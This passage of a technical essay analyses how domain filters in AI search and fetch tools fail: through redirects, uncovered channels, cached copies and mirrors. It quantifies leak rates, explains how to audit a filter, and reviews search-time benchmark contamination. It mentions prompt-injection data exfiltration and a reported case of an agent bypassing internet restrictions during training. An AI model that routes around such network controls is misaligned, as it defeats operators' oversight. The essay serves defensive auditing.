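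The filter could check only the first address. It would find `health.example.org` on the list and admit the request, the software would follow the redirect, and the model would receive the news story. If the log recorded only the requested address, the operator would see only the permitted site. None of the vendors discussed here documents a tool that works like this, but several don't document how they handle redirects.

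A tool could compare every redirect target with the same list. Docker's *Fetch Tool*, the documentation for a tool in Docker's software for running agents, describes this method, in which the software rejects a forbidden host before reading any data from it. In the example, the tool contacts `health.example.org`, receives the redirect, finds that `news.example.com` isn't on the list, and stops. Claude Desktop does the same in Chat and Cowork.

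The third method is to return the new address to the model. When a page redirects to a different host, Claude Code's fetch tool gives the model a short text with the original address and the target, and the model has to make a second fetch to read the page. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, saw this behaviour when he inspected the running program, which followed redirects automatically only within the same host.

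This third method is only as strict as the check on the second request. If the filter enforces an allowlist, it rejects `news.example.com` just as Docker's tool does. In a Code session in Auto mode, however, nothing blocks an unlisted host, so the model can fetch the news story without the user's approval. Because the model has to request the new address separately, the address does at least appear in the record.

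Strict checks can also exclude pages that the operator wanted. Suppose another link on the health site redirects through `clicks.example.net`, which counts visits, and then back to a report on `health.example.org`. A tool that checks only the first address delivers the report, but one that checks every hop stops at the counting service, even though the report is on a permitted site. The operator could add the counting service to the list, but this would also permit everything else on that host.

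Neither Anthropic's Claude API guide *Web fetch tool* (June 2026 edition) nor OpenAI's guide to web search contains a rule for redirects. An operator who controls two websites can test either tool by allowing only one site, redirecting a page on it to the other site, and asking the model to read the redirected page.

### Addresses that have already appeared

Anthropic's API fetch tool also applies a check that is separate from any list. It fetches an address only if the address has already appeared in the conversation. The address may come from the user's message, the results of an earlier search or fetch, or a tool that the developer's own software runs. The fetch tool rejects addresses that come from code running in Anthropic's containers.

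Planted instructions could make a model leak private data by having it build an address that contains the data. Restricting the model to addresses already in the conversation is meant to prevent this and makes it much harder, though Anthropic warns that some risk remains.

As a limit on sources the rule does very little, because each page the model reads adds new addresses to the permitted set. Let F₀ be the addresses in the conversation at the start, including the first search results. If the model fetches a page p from this set, and L(p) is the set of addresses on that page, the permitted set becomes

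F₁ = F₀ ∪ L(p)

and it grows again with every later page. If each page links to 50 pages that the model hasn't yet seen, there are 50 new pages one click from the first result, 2,500 two clicks away and 125,000 three clicks away. They can be on any site that somebody has linked to. Further searches add still more. An operator who wants to limit sources needs an allowlist A as well, so that the model can fetch only the addresses in both sets, F ∩ A.

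When the tool appeared in September 2025, Willison first thought the model could open only addresses that the user had typed. He was disappointed to find that it could also open addresses from search results and fetched pages. The stricter rule would let the user control which pages the model opens, at least if the user reads the addresses before pasting them. It would also prevent most research. Under this rule, the nurse's assistant in the semaglutide example couldn't open any of its search results or the newer notice that one of them linked to.

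### Stored copies, data feeds and opened pages

Operators can also control whether OpenAI's search tool reads the web live, using a setting called `external_web_access` that is on by default. When it is off, the tool uses only pages that OpenAI has already stored or indexed. Those pages can come from any site in the index, so an operator who wants results only from health agencies still needs a domain filter.

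The setting still has practical uses. A change to a page can't affect the answer until OpenAI stores the new version, and a site's owner can't serve the model a special page during the search. But any wrong statements or planted instructions that were on the page when OpenAI stored it remain in the stored copy. The older preview version of the search tool ignores the setting and reads the live web, so an operator using that version could wrongly believe that live access is off.

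Stored copies also raise a problem that Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated when they warned designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, because permissions can change. Claude Code keeps each fetched page for 15 minutes by default, and Anthropic's API fetch tool keeps copies for an unspecified period. Suppose an administrator removes a site from the list five minutes after the agent has read one of its pages. The removal takes effect at once if the software checks the list before looking for a stored copy, but the old page can still reach the model if the software checks only when it contacts the site. The documentation for these tools doesn't specify which comes first. With a 15-minute limit this will seldom matter, and nothing can remove text already in the conversation.

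Besides web pages, OpenAI's search tool can return real-time sport, weather and finance data from third parties, which appears in the `sources` field as `oai-sports`, `oai-weather` and `oai-finance`. These labels aren't domain names, so a domain filter would need a special rule to admit or reject them, and OpenAI's guide doesn't include one. If a user of the hospital's assistant asks about the share price of a company that makes semaglutide, the operator can't tell from the guide whether an allowlist of five health sites would exclude the finance feed. Operators can search their logs for the labels, but the labels don't identify the company that supplied the data.

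Opened pages are a more important omission, because they bring in more text. OpenAI's reasoning models can search, open a page, and look for a phrase within a page, and the tool logs each as a separate action. The guide describes the domain filter as a way to limit results to a set of domains, which clearly covers searches. The filter may well cover opened pages too, since it is set for the whole tool, but the guide doesn't confirm that the tool checks a link on a permitted page before opening it. Anthropic has separate domain lists for search and fetch, so an operator at least knows that both need one, although the fetch tool can't use entries that contain a path.

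### A search tool that stayed on

Even an operator who tries to remove web access completely can miss a channel. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) documents such a case in detail. Rodionov tested versions of an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on three public sets of tasks: ARC-AGI-3 (visual puzzles), AGI Maze (labyrinths) and Terminal-Bench (practical work at the command line). Because solutions to public tasks may be on the web, he ran the agent in a container whose only route to the internet was a proxy that allowed connections only to the model service's domains. He also set Codex's own web search to "disabled" and hid the tasks' original names.

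Search remained available through a second tool in Codex's system for connecting apps. The setting for Codex's own search didn't affect this tool. The proxy didn't block it either, presumably because the search ran on the provider's servers and the results came back over the connection the agent needed to reach the model. For the same reason, the egress allowlist in Claude Desktop doesn't cover provider-run search.

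Rodionov later searched his logs for this tool's name and found attempted calls in 15 of 8,424 runs, or 0.18%. His experimental design determines the number of runs in each set, so a separate rate can be calculated for each.

| Task set | Runs | Runs with an attempted call | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 2,136 | 11 | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1,200 | 1 | 0.08% |
| AGI Maze | 5,088 | 3 | 0.06% |

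The higher rate on Terminal-Bench makes sense because its tasks resemble ordinary technical work, in which people often look things up, while few people would search the web for the way out of a labyrinth.

Rodionov grouped the runs into blocks, each a complete pass through one set of tasks with one version of the agent. The 15 runs fell in five of the 120 blocks, and he excluded all five from his averages, whether or not the calls had succeeded. This removed 415 runs, about 5% of the total. He couldn't afford to repeat them, so five of his results rest on two blocks each and the others on three. Dropping only the 15 runs would have kept more data but might have introduced a bias. An agent is probably more likely to search when it is struggling with a task, so the remaining runs would have leaned slightly towards easier tasks. Rodionov gives a similar reason for rerunning whole sets of tasks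 after technical failures. To fix the problem, he switched off the entire app system.

The 0.18% includes failed calls, so the agent may have read a web page in fewer runs than that. The figure could also be too low, because the log search looked for only one tool and would have missed web access by any other route. Nor does it show whether searching helped. The agent scored 97.88% in the one excluded ARC-AGI-3 block, between the 97.51% and 98.19% it scored in the two blocks that Rodionov kept. But it attempted a search in only one of the excluded block's 25 games, so the average could easily hide a large effect on that game.

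The denominator may also be too large. All 11 attempts on Terminal-Bench came from two of its 24 blocks, and three tasks prompted an attempt in both. Random attempts would be spread much more evenly. Both blocks used the same version of the agent with GPT-5.5, which may have made it more inclined to search, or the tool may not have been available in every run. If it was available only in those two blocks, the rate on Terminal-Bench would be 11 in 178, or about 6%. None of these figures measures how often a domain filter lets through an excluded page, because the experiment had no list of permitted sources.

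### Source filters and containment

The prompts Rodionov reprints don't forbid searching. The agent had a search tool and sometimes tried to use it, so the 15 runs are evidence of an incomplete setting, not of an agent trying to get around its limits.

Source filtering and containment call for different controls. A source filter is for a model that requests pages through its tools and moves on when it gets an error, so an uncovered channel matters roughly in proportion to how often the model happens to use it. Containment has to hold even when an agent keeps looking for another way to get what it wants. That makes the usual frequency of use almost irrelevant, because an agent trying to get out may find the one open channel and use it every time.

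In September 2026, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got past a restriction on its internet access during training (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Anthropic warns customers of its cloud service that "model behavior is not a security control" and that an agent may try a different approach after a site blocks its request. It recommends limited networking with an explicit list of hosts, and permission rules for the agent's tools. If an agent must have unrestricted internet access, Anthropic advises keeping secrets and sensitive files out of the sandbox and giving the agent only the credentials its task requires.

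## How often excluded pages get through an enforced list

The filter may not work every time, even at a step of the search that the list covers. In 2026 a developer reported that blocked domains had appeared among the sources of OpenAI's search tool in 13 of 213 test cases (6.1%). This seems to be the only such count published for these services, and it is hard to interpret.

### What counts as a leak

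A leak occurs when a tool accepts a domain list but still returns a page that the list excludes under the tool's own matching rules. Misspelt entries, channels the list never covered and copies of excluded material on permitted sites are separate problems. An excluded page can appear at four stages, and each stage requires different evidence.

| Stage | What happens | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The tool returns text from the page after applying the filter | The raw tool results, if the provider shows them |
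| Listed as consulted | The provider's log includes the page's address | A field such as OpenAI's `sources` |
| Cited | The answer displays the address | The citations |
| Visibly used | The answer contains a detail found only on that page | A comparison of the answer with the page |

An excluded page can reach one stage of a search and not the others. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude write code that discards irrelevant results, so the tool can retrieve a page that Claude never reads. A model can also read a page that is then left out of the answer. In *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, a forum thread from before OpenAI's API had domain filters, one reply suggested using the prompt to "filter the final output", which would remove the blocked site only after the model had read it.

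A model can cite an excluded site without retrieving anything. TAhern-215, in *[Bug] search_domain_filter Ignored, Returns Hallucinated/Broken Links*, reported such a case to Perplexity in May 2025. The request limited the search to `cnn.com`, but the answer linked to stories in the New York Times and the Washington Post. Neither link worked, the response's citation list was empty, and one story was about a Texas senator who doesn't exist. The model almost certainly made up both stories. Anyone counting links to excluded sites would record two leaks, although there is no sign that the filter let anything through.

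A leak rate also needs a denominator. Let f be the filter's failure rate, the share of searches with a leak among those that would have returned an excluded page without the filter. Let b be the share of all searches that would have returned one. The leak rate per search is then

p = b × f

An allowlist excludes most of the web, so b is usually close to 1. A blocklist of a few obscure sites may have a very small b, so its filter could fail completely without the operator noticing for weeks.

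### The 13 cases

The developer described the problem in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Each test gave GPT-5.4-mini a company's website, asked for basic information about the company and required the model to search. The developer had ruled out the usual mistakes, such as using the older preview tool, putting `https://` in the entries or blocking more than 100 domains.

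If the 213 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) is 3.6% to 10.2%. But the developer later wrote that the count varied between runs: "Sometimes it is 5, sometimes 13, and sometimes 65." If all three runs had 213 cases, the rates were 2.3%, 6.1% and 30.5%. A constant rate would have produced a count of about 28 per run, and chance would rarely move a count more than ten away from that. Something probably changed between the runs, so the interval understates the uncertainty.

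The developer didn't report a run without the blocklist, so b is unknown. If the blocked sites would have appeared in every case without the filter, it stopped about 94% of them, but if they would have appeared in only 13 cases, it stopped none.

The developer and the first respondent suggested several causes. Each makes a different prediction.

| Possible cause | What one would expect to see | A test |
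|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python library drops the blocklist | Blocked sites appear as often as with no filter | Send the same request without the library |
| The filter compares host names wrongly | The same addresses leak every time | Test `example.com` and `www.example.com` separately |
| The filter checks an address before a redirect | The logged host differs from the one in the search result | Block a site that redirects elsewhere, and the site it redirects to |
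| The log includes results that the filter later removes | Blocked addresses are in `sources`, but their content never affects answers | Put an invented fact on a blocked page and ask about it |
| OpenAI's servers apply the filter inconsistently | Identical requests give different results, with bad periods | Repeat the same requests over several days |

The Python explanation has some support, since another respondent confirmed that the library's definition of the search tool omitted the blocklist field, though the API accepted it. But such definitions mainly help editors and code checkers, and Python doesn't normally remove a field that a definition omits. OpenAI's sample code in Go and Java adds the blocklist as an extra field, which suggests that those libraries' definitions also omit it and that the API can still receive the list.

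The fourth explanation would mean that the 13 cases weren't leaks. OpenAI's guide describes `sources` both as the addresses "retrieved during a web search" and as those the model consulted. These lists would differ if the filter ran after the search retrieved the pages but before the model received them. An intermittent fault on OpenAI's servers fits the changing counts best, but the thread doesn't contain enough evidence to decide between the explanations.

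The respondent who confirmed the gap in the library couldn't reproduce the leak. The developer hadn't seen it again either, but had run the workflow only two or three more times, so this is weak evidence that the fault was fixed. If the fault affected half of all runs, three runs in a row without a leak would happen one time in eight.

### Rejected requests and silent failures

*Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw* covers six test runs by Agent Ecosystem Testing, an independent project that tests AI tools. The project dates the work to March 2026. Five runs used GPT-4o and one used GPT-5. Each run included one request with an allowlist and one with a blocklist, and 11 of these 12 requests failed with an error.

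Some errors came from the request format. The first version included a `type` field that the API didn't recognise. For the blocklist, the project tried `exclude_domains`, `excluded_domains` and `blocked_domains`, according to Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Friction*. The API rejected all three, including `blocked_domains`, the name in OpenAI's current guide. It accepted `blocked_domains` in the forum case, so support for that name probably changed at some point. Other requests failed because the API rejected the whole filter setting, even on the tool for which OpenAI documents it.

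The one success was an allowlist request that returned two sources, both on `apnews.com`. The project's summary lists this request under the first run, but its detailed table lists it under the second. The request used the older preview tool, which does not support filters, according to OpenAI's current guide. The filter apparently still had an effect, since the project's other searches returned 12 sources each. But two sources are far too few to estimate how often excluded pages get through. Even if three quarters of the results had been off the list, two chosen at random would both be on it one time in 16.

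The 11 errors aren't leaks, because the API rejected each request before any search ran, and the operator finds out immediately. Anthropic's API returns a similar error when a request has both an allowlist and a blocklist. However, some programs respond to an error by sending a simpler request, and if that request has no filter, the user gets an answer from the open web.

LiteLLM's documentation page *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Web Search* lists the domain field as ignored and notes that queries over 200 characters are cut short. A source preference at the end of a long query could therefore be dropped silently, and the search would still return results.

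Lists can also fail silently when the agent has to supply them itself. In the AWS article that HKU SPACE AI Hub reposted, sample code for a service with 200 customers relies on the prompt to make the agent attach the right list to every search. AWS says the healthcare customer's agent "will never cite Reddit or WebMD", but also warns that this method "isn't hard enforcement". If the agent forgets the list, excluded pages can get through even when the filter works, because it has no list to apply. Operators therefore need to log the list sent with each search as well as the results.

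### Promises and complaints from other services

None of the providers discussed here publishes a measured leak rate, and no independent study seems to have measured one systematically, so the available evidence consists of promises and complaints.

AWS makes the most specific promise, that "every result you do receive satisfies your specified filter criteria", though it accepts that filtering may leave fewer results. Its AgentCore applies the list when it queries its index, then checks the raw results again and discards any without a recognisable domain. The second check is a good reason to expect few leaks, but AWS gives no test results. Filters that act only through the query lack this check. In Google Cloud's sample code for using Claude's search tool, a comment beside the blocklist mentions the `NOT site:` search operator. If the tool blocks sites only by adding that operator, the blocking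 depends entirely on the search engine applying it correctly.

Tavily's help page words the restriction strictly, but the January 2026 index of its developer forum includes a thread titled "Include_domains returns results from domains not on the list". A complaint like this can prompt a test, but without a count of successful searches it is almost no evidence of how often the problem occurs.

Filters can also remove sites they should allow. In *Exclude domains filter more than exclude domains i entered*, a developer building a newsletter blocked YouTube, X, Instagram and Facebook in Tavily and found that other sites had disappeared too. One possible cause is simple text matching, which would block `netflix.com` because it ends in `x.com`. An audit that checks only whether excluded pages get through would not detect this error.

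### How small rates add up

The chance of a leak grows with the number of searches in a task, just as it grows with the number of addresses in a single answer. If each search independently has a 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one in n searches is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 26% for 30 searches. Anthropic expects simple factual questions to take one to three searches and comparisons to take ten or more, so a long research task could easily reach 30.

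| Leak rate per search | 3 searches | 10 searches | 30 searches | 100 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 78.5% | 99.4% |

An operator who wants at most a 1% chance of any excluded page getting through in a 30-search task needs a system that lets one through in no more than about one in 3,000 searches.

Real searches aren't independent, because an agent asks related questions within a task and the same pages keep ranking highly. If the filter mishandles one of those pages, it will probably do so again in the next search. Server faults also come in bursts, as the forum counts suggest.

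This clustering greatly changes the number of tasks affected. If 100 tasks run 30 searches each and 1% of the 3,000 searches leak, there are 30 leaks. They could affect 30 tasks, with one leak in each, or a single task in which every search leaks. Assuming that leaks are independent gives about 26 affected tasks, close to the maximum of 30. An operator worried about planted instructions could reasonably plan for 26, since one leak may be enough for an attack. Someone concerned about answer quality may worry more about a single task full of excluded pages.

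### An audit that an operator can run

An operator can measure the failure rate with a few hundred well-chosen requests. The operator first finds questions for which an unfiltered search reliably returns a site that the list excludes, since a question that never brings up an excluded site can't test the filter. The operator then repeats these questions with the list switched on, requiring the model to search each time, and checks that permitted sites still appear.

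Search and fetch need separate tests because different software may check them. The operator can test search with the fetch tool switched off, where possible, and test fetch by supplying addresses directly, including subdomains and redirects. It helps to have two test sites, one permitted and one excluded, and to put an invented fact on each page of the excluded site. If an answer contains the fact, the model has used the page. The excluded site's server log also gives the operator some evidence that doesn't depend on the provider, because it records live visits, though using a stored copy would add no new entry.

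For every request, the operator should keep the exact text sent, the tool version, the model, the time, the full source log, the citations and the answer. OpenAI's Java and Ruby samples for listing sources read only the search actions and skip pages that the model opened, so an audit based on them could miss excluded pages that the model opened. The logs can also be wrong. In *Web_search_call returns wrong query when multiple searches are performed*, a developer asked about tax changes in Austria and Romania and got two different sets of sources, both logged under the Austrian query.

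A model's own account of what it read needs to be checked against a log. In Agent Ecosystem Testing's *ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw*, a model reported using 12 distinct sources for an answer that had a single citation. The testers could not check this because the interface gave them no source log.

The sample size depends on how many leaks the audit finds. To support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least this many independent opportunities:

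| Leaks found | Opportunities needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

To claim a leak rate under 1% with 95% confidence, an operator needs 299 opportunities with no leaks, because 299 is the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If the true rate were 1% or more, that result would occur at most 5% of the time. A claim of under 0.1% requires 2,995 opportunities with no leaks. A filter with a true rate of 0.5% would usually fail the smaller test, since it has only a 22% chance of no leaks in 299 opportunities. Operators who expect a few leaks should choose a larger sample before they start, because adding cases after each leak until the result looks acceptable would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

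Repeating a few questions provides less evidence than asking the same number of different ones. If the operator asks each question m times and results for the same question have correlation ρ, then n requests are worth roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 30 questions asked ten times each and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 requests are worth about 107. If no excluded pages appeared, the operator could then claim only that the rate at which they get through is under about 2.8%. Asking 300 different questions over several days is better, with some repeated afterward to look for intermittent faults.

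The audit result applies only to the configuration that the operator tested. AgentCore, for example, accepts domain lists with individual searches only in version 1.2.0 and later of its search connector, so an audit of 1.2.0 doesn't apply to an application still using 1.1.0. Operators should repeat the audit, at least on a small scale, whenever the model, search tool or client library changes.

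## Why a page's address does not settle where its content came from

A domain filter checks a page's host, but its operator wants to know the origin of every statement on the page, meaning the person or body that first produced it. Even a filter that never fails can control origin only if the host identifies who produced the page's content, so that everything on `who.int`, for example, comes from the World Health Organization. A page has one host but may contain statements from dozens of origins, and checking the host is a good substitute for checking the origin only where the two match.

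The assumption fails in several ordinary situations.

| Page | Host that the filter checks | Origin of the content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news agency's story in a local newspaper | The newspaper | The news agency | A block on the agency's site doesn't stop the story |
| A mirror, which is a full copy of a site at another address | The mirror | The copied site | A block on the original doesn't stop the copy |
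| An encyclopedia article that summarises a blocked site | The encyclopedia | The blocked site | The site's claims get through in new words |
| A file on a code host | The code host | Whoever uploaded it | One entry admits or blocks every uploader |
| A health agency's page that quotes a drug company | The agency | The company | An allowlist of agencies admits the company's claims |

How much each case matters depends on the operator's purpose. An operator who blocks a news agency for lack of a licence has a problem with the newspaper's copy, because the newspaper's licence may not cover an AI application. The encyclopedia article may be harmless to that operator, since copyright generally protects wording, not facts. But an operator who blocked a site for being unreliable gets the same unreliable claims from a more respectable address. The public agency chose to publish the company's statement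 on its page, which may be all the assurance a hospital wants, although a patient who sees the agency cited could mistake the company's claim for an official finding.

### Why test questions make good tracers

It is usually very hard to tell where a statement in a model's answer came from. The sentence "Semaglutide can cause nausea" would look the same whether it came from a permitted agency's site, a blog, or the model's training data.

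Benchmarks, the sets of questions used to compare models, are easier to trace. A benchmark question often has long and distinctive wording, a known publisher and a known release date. If a page contains the question word for word, with its answer, the text almost certainly came from the benchmark or from the exam the benchmark drew on. Researchers can block the site known to host the question, run the test, and check the log for copies from other sites. They can also measure how much those copies raise the score.

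Search-time contamination occurs when a model retrieves test questions or answers from the web during a test. We can't infer from its frequency how often other excluded material reaches a model indirectly, because students and exam-preparation companies have strong reasons to copy exam questions, while few people have a reason to copy, say, a notice about drug storage. Studies of this contamination can still show how copies get around an address-based block.

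### Blocking Hugging Face

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-written questions on more than a hundred subjects), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They logged every source the agents retrieved and looked for copies of the benchmarks on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets.

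Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were gated on Hugging Face, so users had to request access to the datasets. Other people then uploaded ungated copies to the same site. Some uploaders also removed the canary string, a marker that helps model developers keep a benchmark out of their training data. The copies share a domain with the official versions, so a domain list can't separate them.

| Benchmark | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
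|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

The table gives the share of questions for which each agent retrieved a copy. For GPQA, it gives the share of attempts, because the agents answered each question four times. The paper's summary gives a figure of about 3%, which is right for Humanity's Last Exam but too high for the rest. Pooling all nine results gives 2.1%.

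These shares are approximate because the check used only addresses. It counted any Hugging Face address containing `hle` as a copy of Humanity's Last Exam, so it would have included a dataset with `athletes` in its name and missed a copy of the exam under an unrelated name.

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored over ten points higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research about twenty points higher. The contaminated questions could simply have been easier, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and ran them again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, apparently in percentage points. This is good evidence that the copies had helped, since the questions were the same both times.

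A fall of 15 points on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by about half a point. The paper mentions two models only 2.2 points apart on this benchmark, so the contamination it detected wouldn't have reversed their order.

With the block in place, overall scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell only modestly, and far less than when the agents had no search at all. The researchers infer that much of the helpful evidence, and possibly many leaked answers, came from research papers, blogs and mirrors. The leaks are uncertain because an agent can also find an answer on the open web through legitimate research, and the check could recognise copies only on Hugging Face.

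A date limit should be a stronger test, because no copy can be older than the original. When the researchers restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA again fell below those from unrestricted search, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. This suggests that later pages contributed to the unrestricted scores, and some of those pages may have copied or discussed the questions. But a later page can also be a legitimate source that explains an old fact better than earlier pages did. Perplexity's date filter also relies on the dates that pages supply, so a page with no date may get past it.

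In the same study, agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that those agents' search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. Blocking Hugging Face would therefore have changed almost nothing for these agents, whether or not they were finding answers on other sites.

### Exam sites, forums and question banks

A year later, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for copies in other places in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They used six medical benchmarks with 6,803 questions in all, most of them from medical exams, which people copy widely. They mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba that records every search and every page it visits.

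The study distinguishes three kinds of leakage. In metadata leakage, the search results include an address that appears to belong to a benchmark or exam site. In question-context leakage, the agent retrieves the question's wording or its source article, but not the answer. In explicit answer leakage, the agent retrieves the question and the correct answer together.

To detect explicit answers, the researchers gave the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text to another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. They told it to flag text only if it contained long verbatim stretches of the question with the answer attached, and not to count a similar case with a different patient. People then checked the results. On MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, the detector's precision was about 95% (37 of 39 flags were correct). On Medbullets it produced no false positives and caught 83% of the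 leaks, though that percentage is based on at most 12 cases. None of these counts would include paraphrased copies.

The leaked answers came from many kinds of site that a block on Hugging Face would not have covered. The researchers' list of suspicious addresses includes the flashcard site Quizlet, the document-sharing site Scribd, homework help services, Indian exam-preparation sites and Facebook pages. In one case the agent found the answer on Chegg, a study-help site, and used it in place of its own reasoning.

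The following table combines the paper's counts and percentages. The last column shows how much the leaks would have raised the total score if, without them, the agent would have done as well on the leaked questions as on the rest.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest | Implied rise in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97.1% | 91.1% | 0.2 points |
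| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 97.6% | 94.4% | 0.2 points |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 94.9% | 84.7% | 2.5 points |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 73.9% | 40.3% | 0.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, checked biology and chemistry questions | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 23.3% | 1.5 points |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 88.9% | 75.8% | 0.4 points |

MedMCQA, which draws on entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India, is by far the worst affected. The agent retrieved the answers to nearly a quarter of its questions. It didn't always answer correctly after finding a leaked answer, partly because some websites list the options in a different order. The agent might copy "B" from a page where B was a different drug, and sometimes needed another turn or two to detect the mismatch.

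Commercial agents can have the same problem. When Wang and colleagues ran Gemini Deep Research on the first 100 MedQA questions, it visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of them. Step Deep Research, from a Chinese company, did so for nine, and the researchers suggest this is because its search service favours Chinese sources and so finds fewer English exam sites. Tongyi retrieved answers to only 2.7% of the full MedQA set, but that figure was counted differently. For the commercial agents, the researchers could see only which pages the agent had visited, so they matched the questions with those pages and checked the matches by hand.

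Gemini got 99% right with search and 97% without it, so the leaked answers could have added very little to its score, despite the 60% figure. For an operator, though, the 60% is more relevant. If those pages had belonged to an unlicensed publisher, Gemini would have used the publisher's material for most of its answers, even those it could have given without search.

### What leaked and clean questions can be compared for

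The implied rises in the table depend on Wang and colleagues' stated assumption that leaked and clean questions are about equally difficult. There are reasons to think the leaked questions could be either easier or harder.

An agent searches longer when a question is hard, which gives it more chances to find a copy. Suppose an agent would get 60% of hard questions and 85% of easy ones right without leaks. If the answers to all the hard questions leak, but none of the others do, and the leaks raise its accuracy on the hard questions to 85%, it will score the same on leaked and clean questions even though the leaks added 25 points on the hard ones. Something like this seems to have happened on GPQA in the Hugging Face study. Accuracy was no higher on the contaminated questions than on the others, yet Sonar Deep Research did worse on the same questions once the researchers blocked the site.

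The opposite bias is also plausible. The questions people copy most may be old and well known, so a model may have seen them in training and would do well on them without help from the web.

The headline estimate in Wang and colleagues, that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%, has a further weakness. It appears to come from the 149 Humanity's Last Exam questions, where the agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the 77 questions whose search results contained no suspicious address. But the agent retrieved an explicit answer to only three questions in the full set. Even if it would have got all three wrong without help, they would explain only two points of the four-point gap.

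The rest of the gap comes from questions with metadata leakage, and the test for that is very loose. It flags any address from GitHub and any address containing words such as "quiz", "question" or "test", so a hospital's page about a blood test could trigger it. Among questions with no other leakage, the agent correctly answered 18 of the 66 with a flagged address and 16 of the 77 without one. A difference that small could easily be chance. On two of the six benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, the agent did worse on questions with a flagged address.

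The paper also tracks the agent's answers from turn to turn. On MedMCQA, 19% of its provisional answers were right just before it found a leaked answer, and 79% were right just after. This increase shows that the agent used what it found, but it exaggerates the benefit, because the researchers counted turns with no provisional answer as wrong and the agent might have reached the right answer later anyway.

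Blocking the copies and repeating the same questions, as in the Hugging Face study, avoids most of these difficulties. This is harder when the copies are on dozens of sites, because the researchers first have to find them all.

### How many addresses one paper has

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gives a good idea of how many addresses such a block needs. It presents a benchmark in which an agent tries to improve on the methods in five machine-learning papers from 2025. The agent gets each paper's data and weaker baseline methods, but not the paper's own solution. It also gets web search, because the task includes surveying earlier work. The researchers therefore had to block the five papers while leaving the rest of the literature available.

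They did this with a date limit and a separate set of blocked addresses for each paper. The five sets contain 160 addresses, or 32 per paper.

| Kind of site | Blocked addresses |
|---|---|
| arXiv, the preprint server | 57 |
| Mirrors and archives | 31 |
| Official conference proceedings | 21 |
| Authors' and project pages | 19 |
| GitHub | 16 |
| Academic aggregators | 16 |

Mirrors, archives and aggregators make up 47 of the 160 known copies, so a list covering only the sites where authors and conferences publish would have missed 29% of them. Even the list for one paper, at 29 to 34 addresses, exceeds xAI's limit of five entries and Perplexity's limit of 20. The researchers could have shortened it by blocking whole domains, but blocking arXiv would also have removed most of the earlier work the agent was supposed to read.

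The date limit excluded pages published after the end of 2024, so it can also catch copies that nobody listed. But first drafts of two of the five papers went online in October 2024. If the search engine dated those drafts correctly, only the address list kept them out. Garikaparthi and colleagues' list shows how much work a careful block takes, but they don't report how often a blocked page would otherwise have appeared, or whether any unlisted copy got through.

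Dates also need checking. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of agents on recent biomedical studies, notes that databases often give January 1 when they lack the exact date, which can make a paper from November look ten months older. Its tools therefore apply the date limit in the query and check each returned record again. In 17,429 tool calls, they returned 8,071 records, none with a date after the limit. This result is mainly evidence that the software worked, because the second check is meant to remove any record dated after the limit, but it can't be used to detect records whose dates are wrong.

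A page with an early date may also contain later additions. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, grades such additions from 0 to 4. With a cutoff of January 2021, a footer that reads "Copyright 2024" scores 0, and text that reveals the outcome being forecast scores 4. The same scale would suit domain lists. A permitted page might name a blocked site in its footer or carry a full copy of one of that site's articles. Both are excluded content, but only the article is likely to matter.

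Some researchers have concluded that only a person can decide. *RMA* (2026), which describes AI agents for research mathematics, required a person to screen each web address instead of relying on a fixed blocklist, because a normally acceptable site may have a page that discusses the problem being tested. This is reasonable for a handful of mathematical problems, but not for an assistant that retrieves tens of thousands of pages a day.

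### Which kinds of leak a block can stop

A domain list can only affect what a model retrieves, and an answer can also reach the model in other ways. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five types by the countermeasures that fail against them.

| Type | What gives the answer away | What works against it | What fails against it |
|---|---|---|---|
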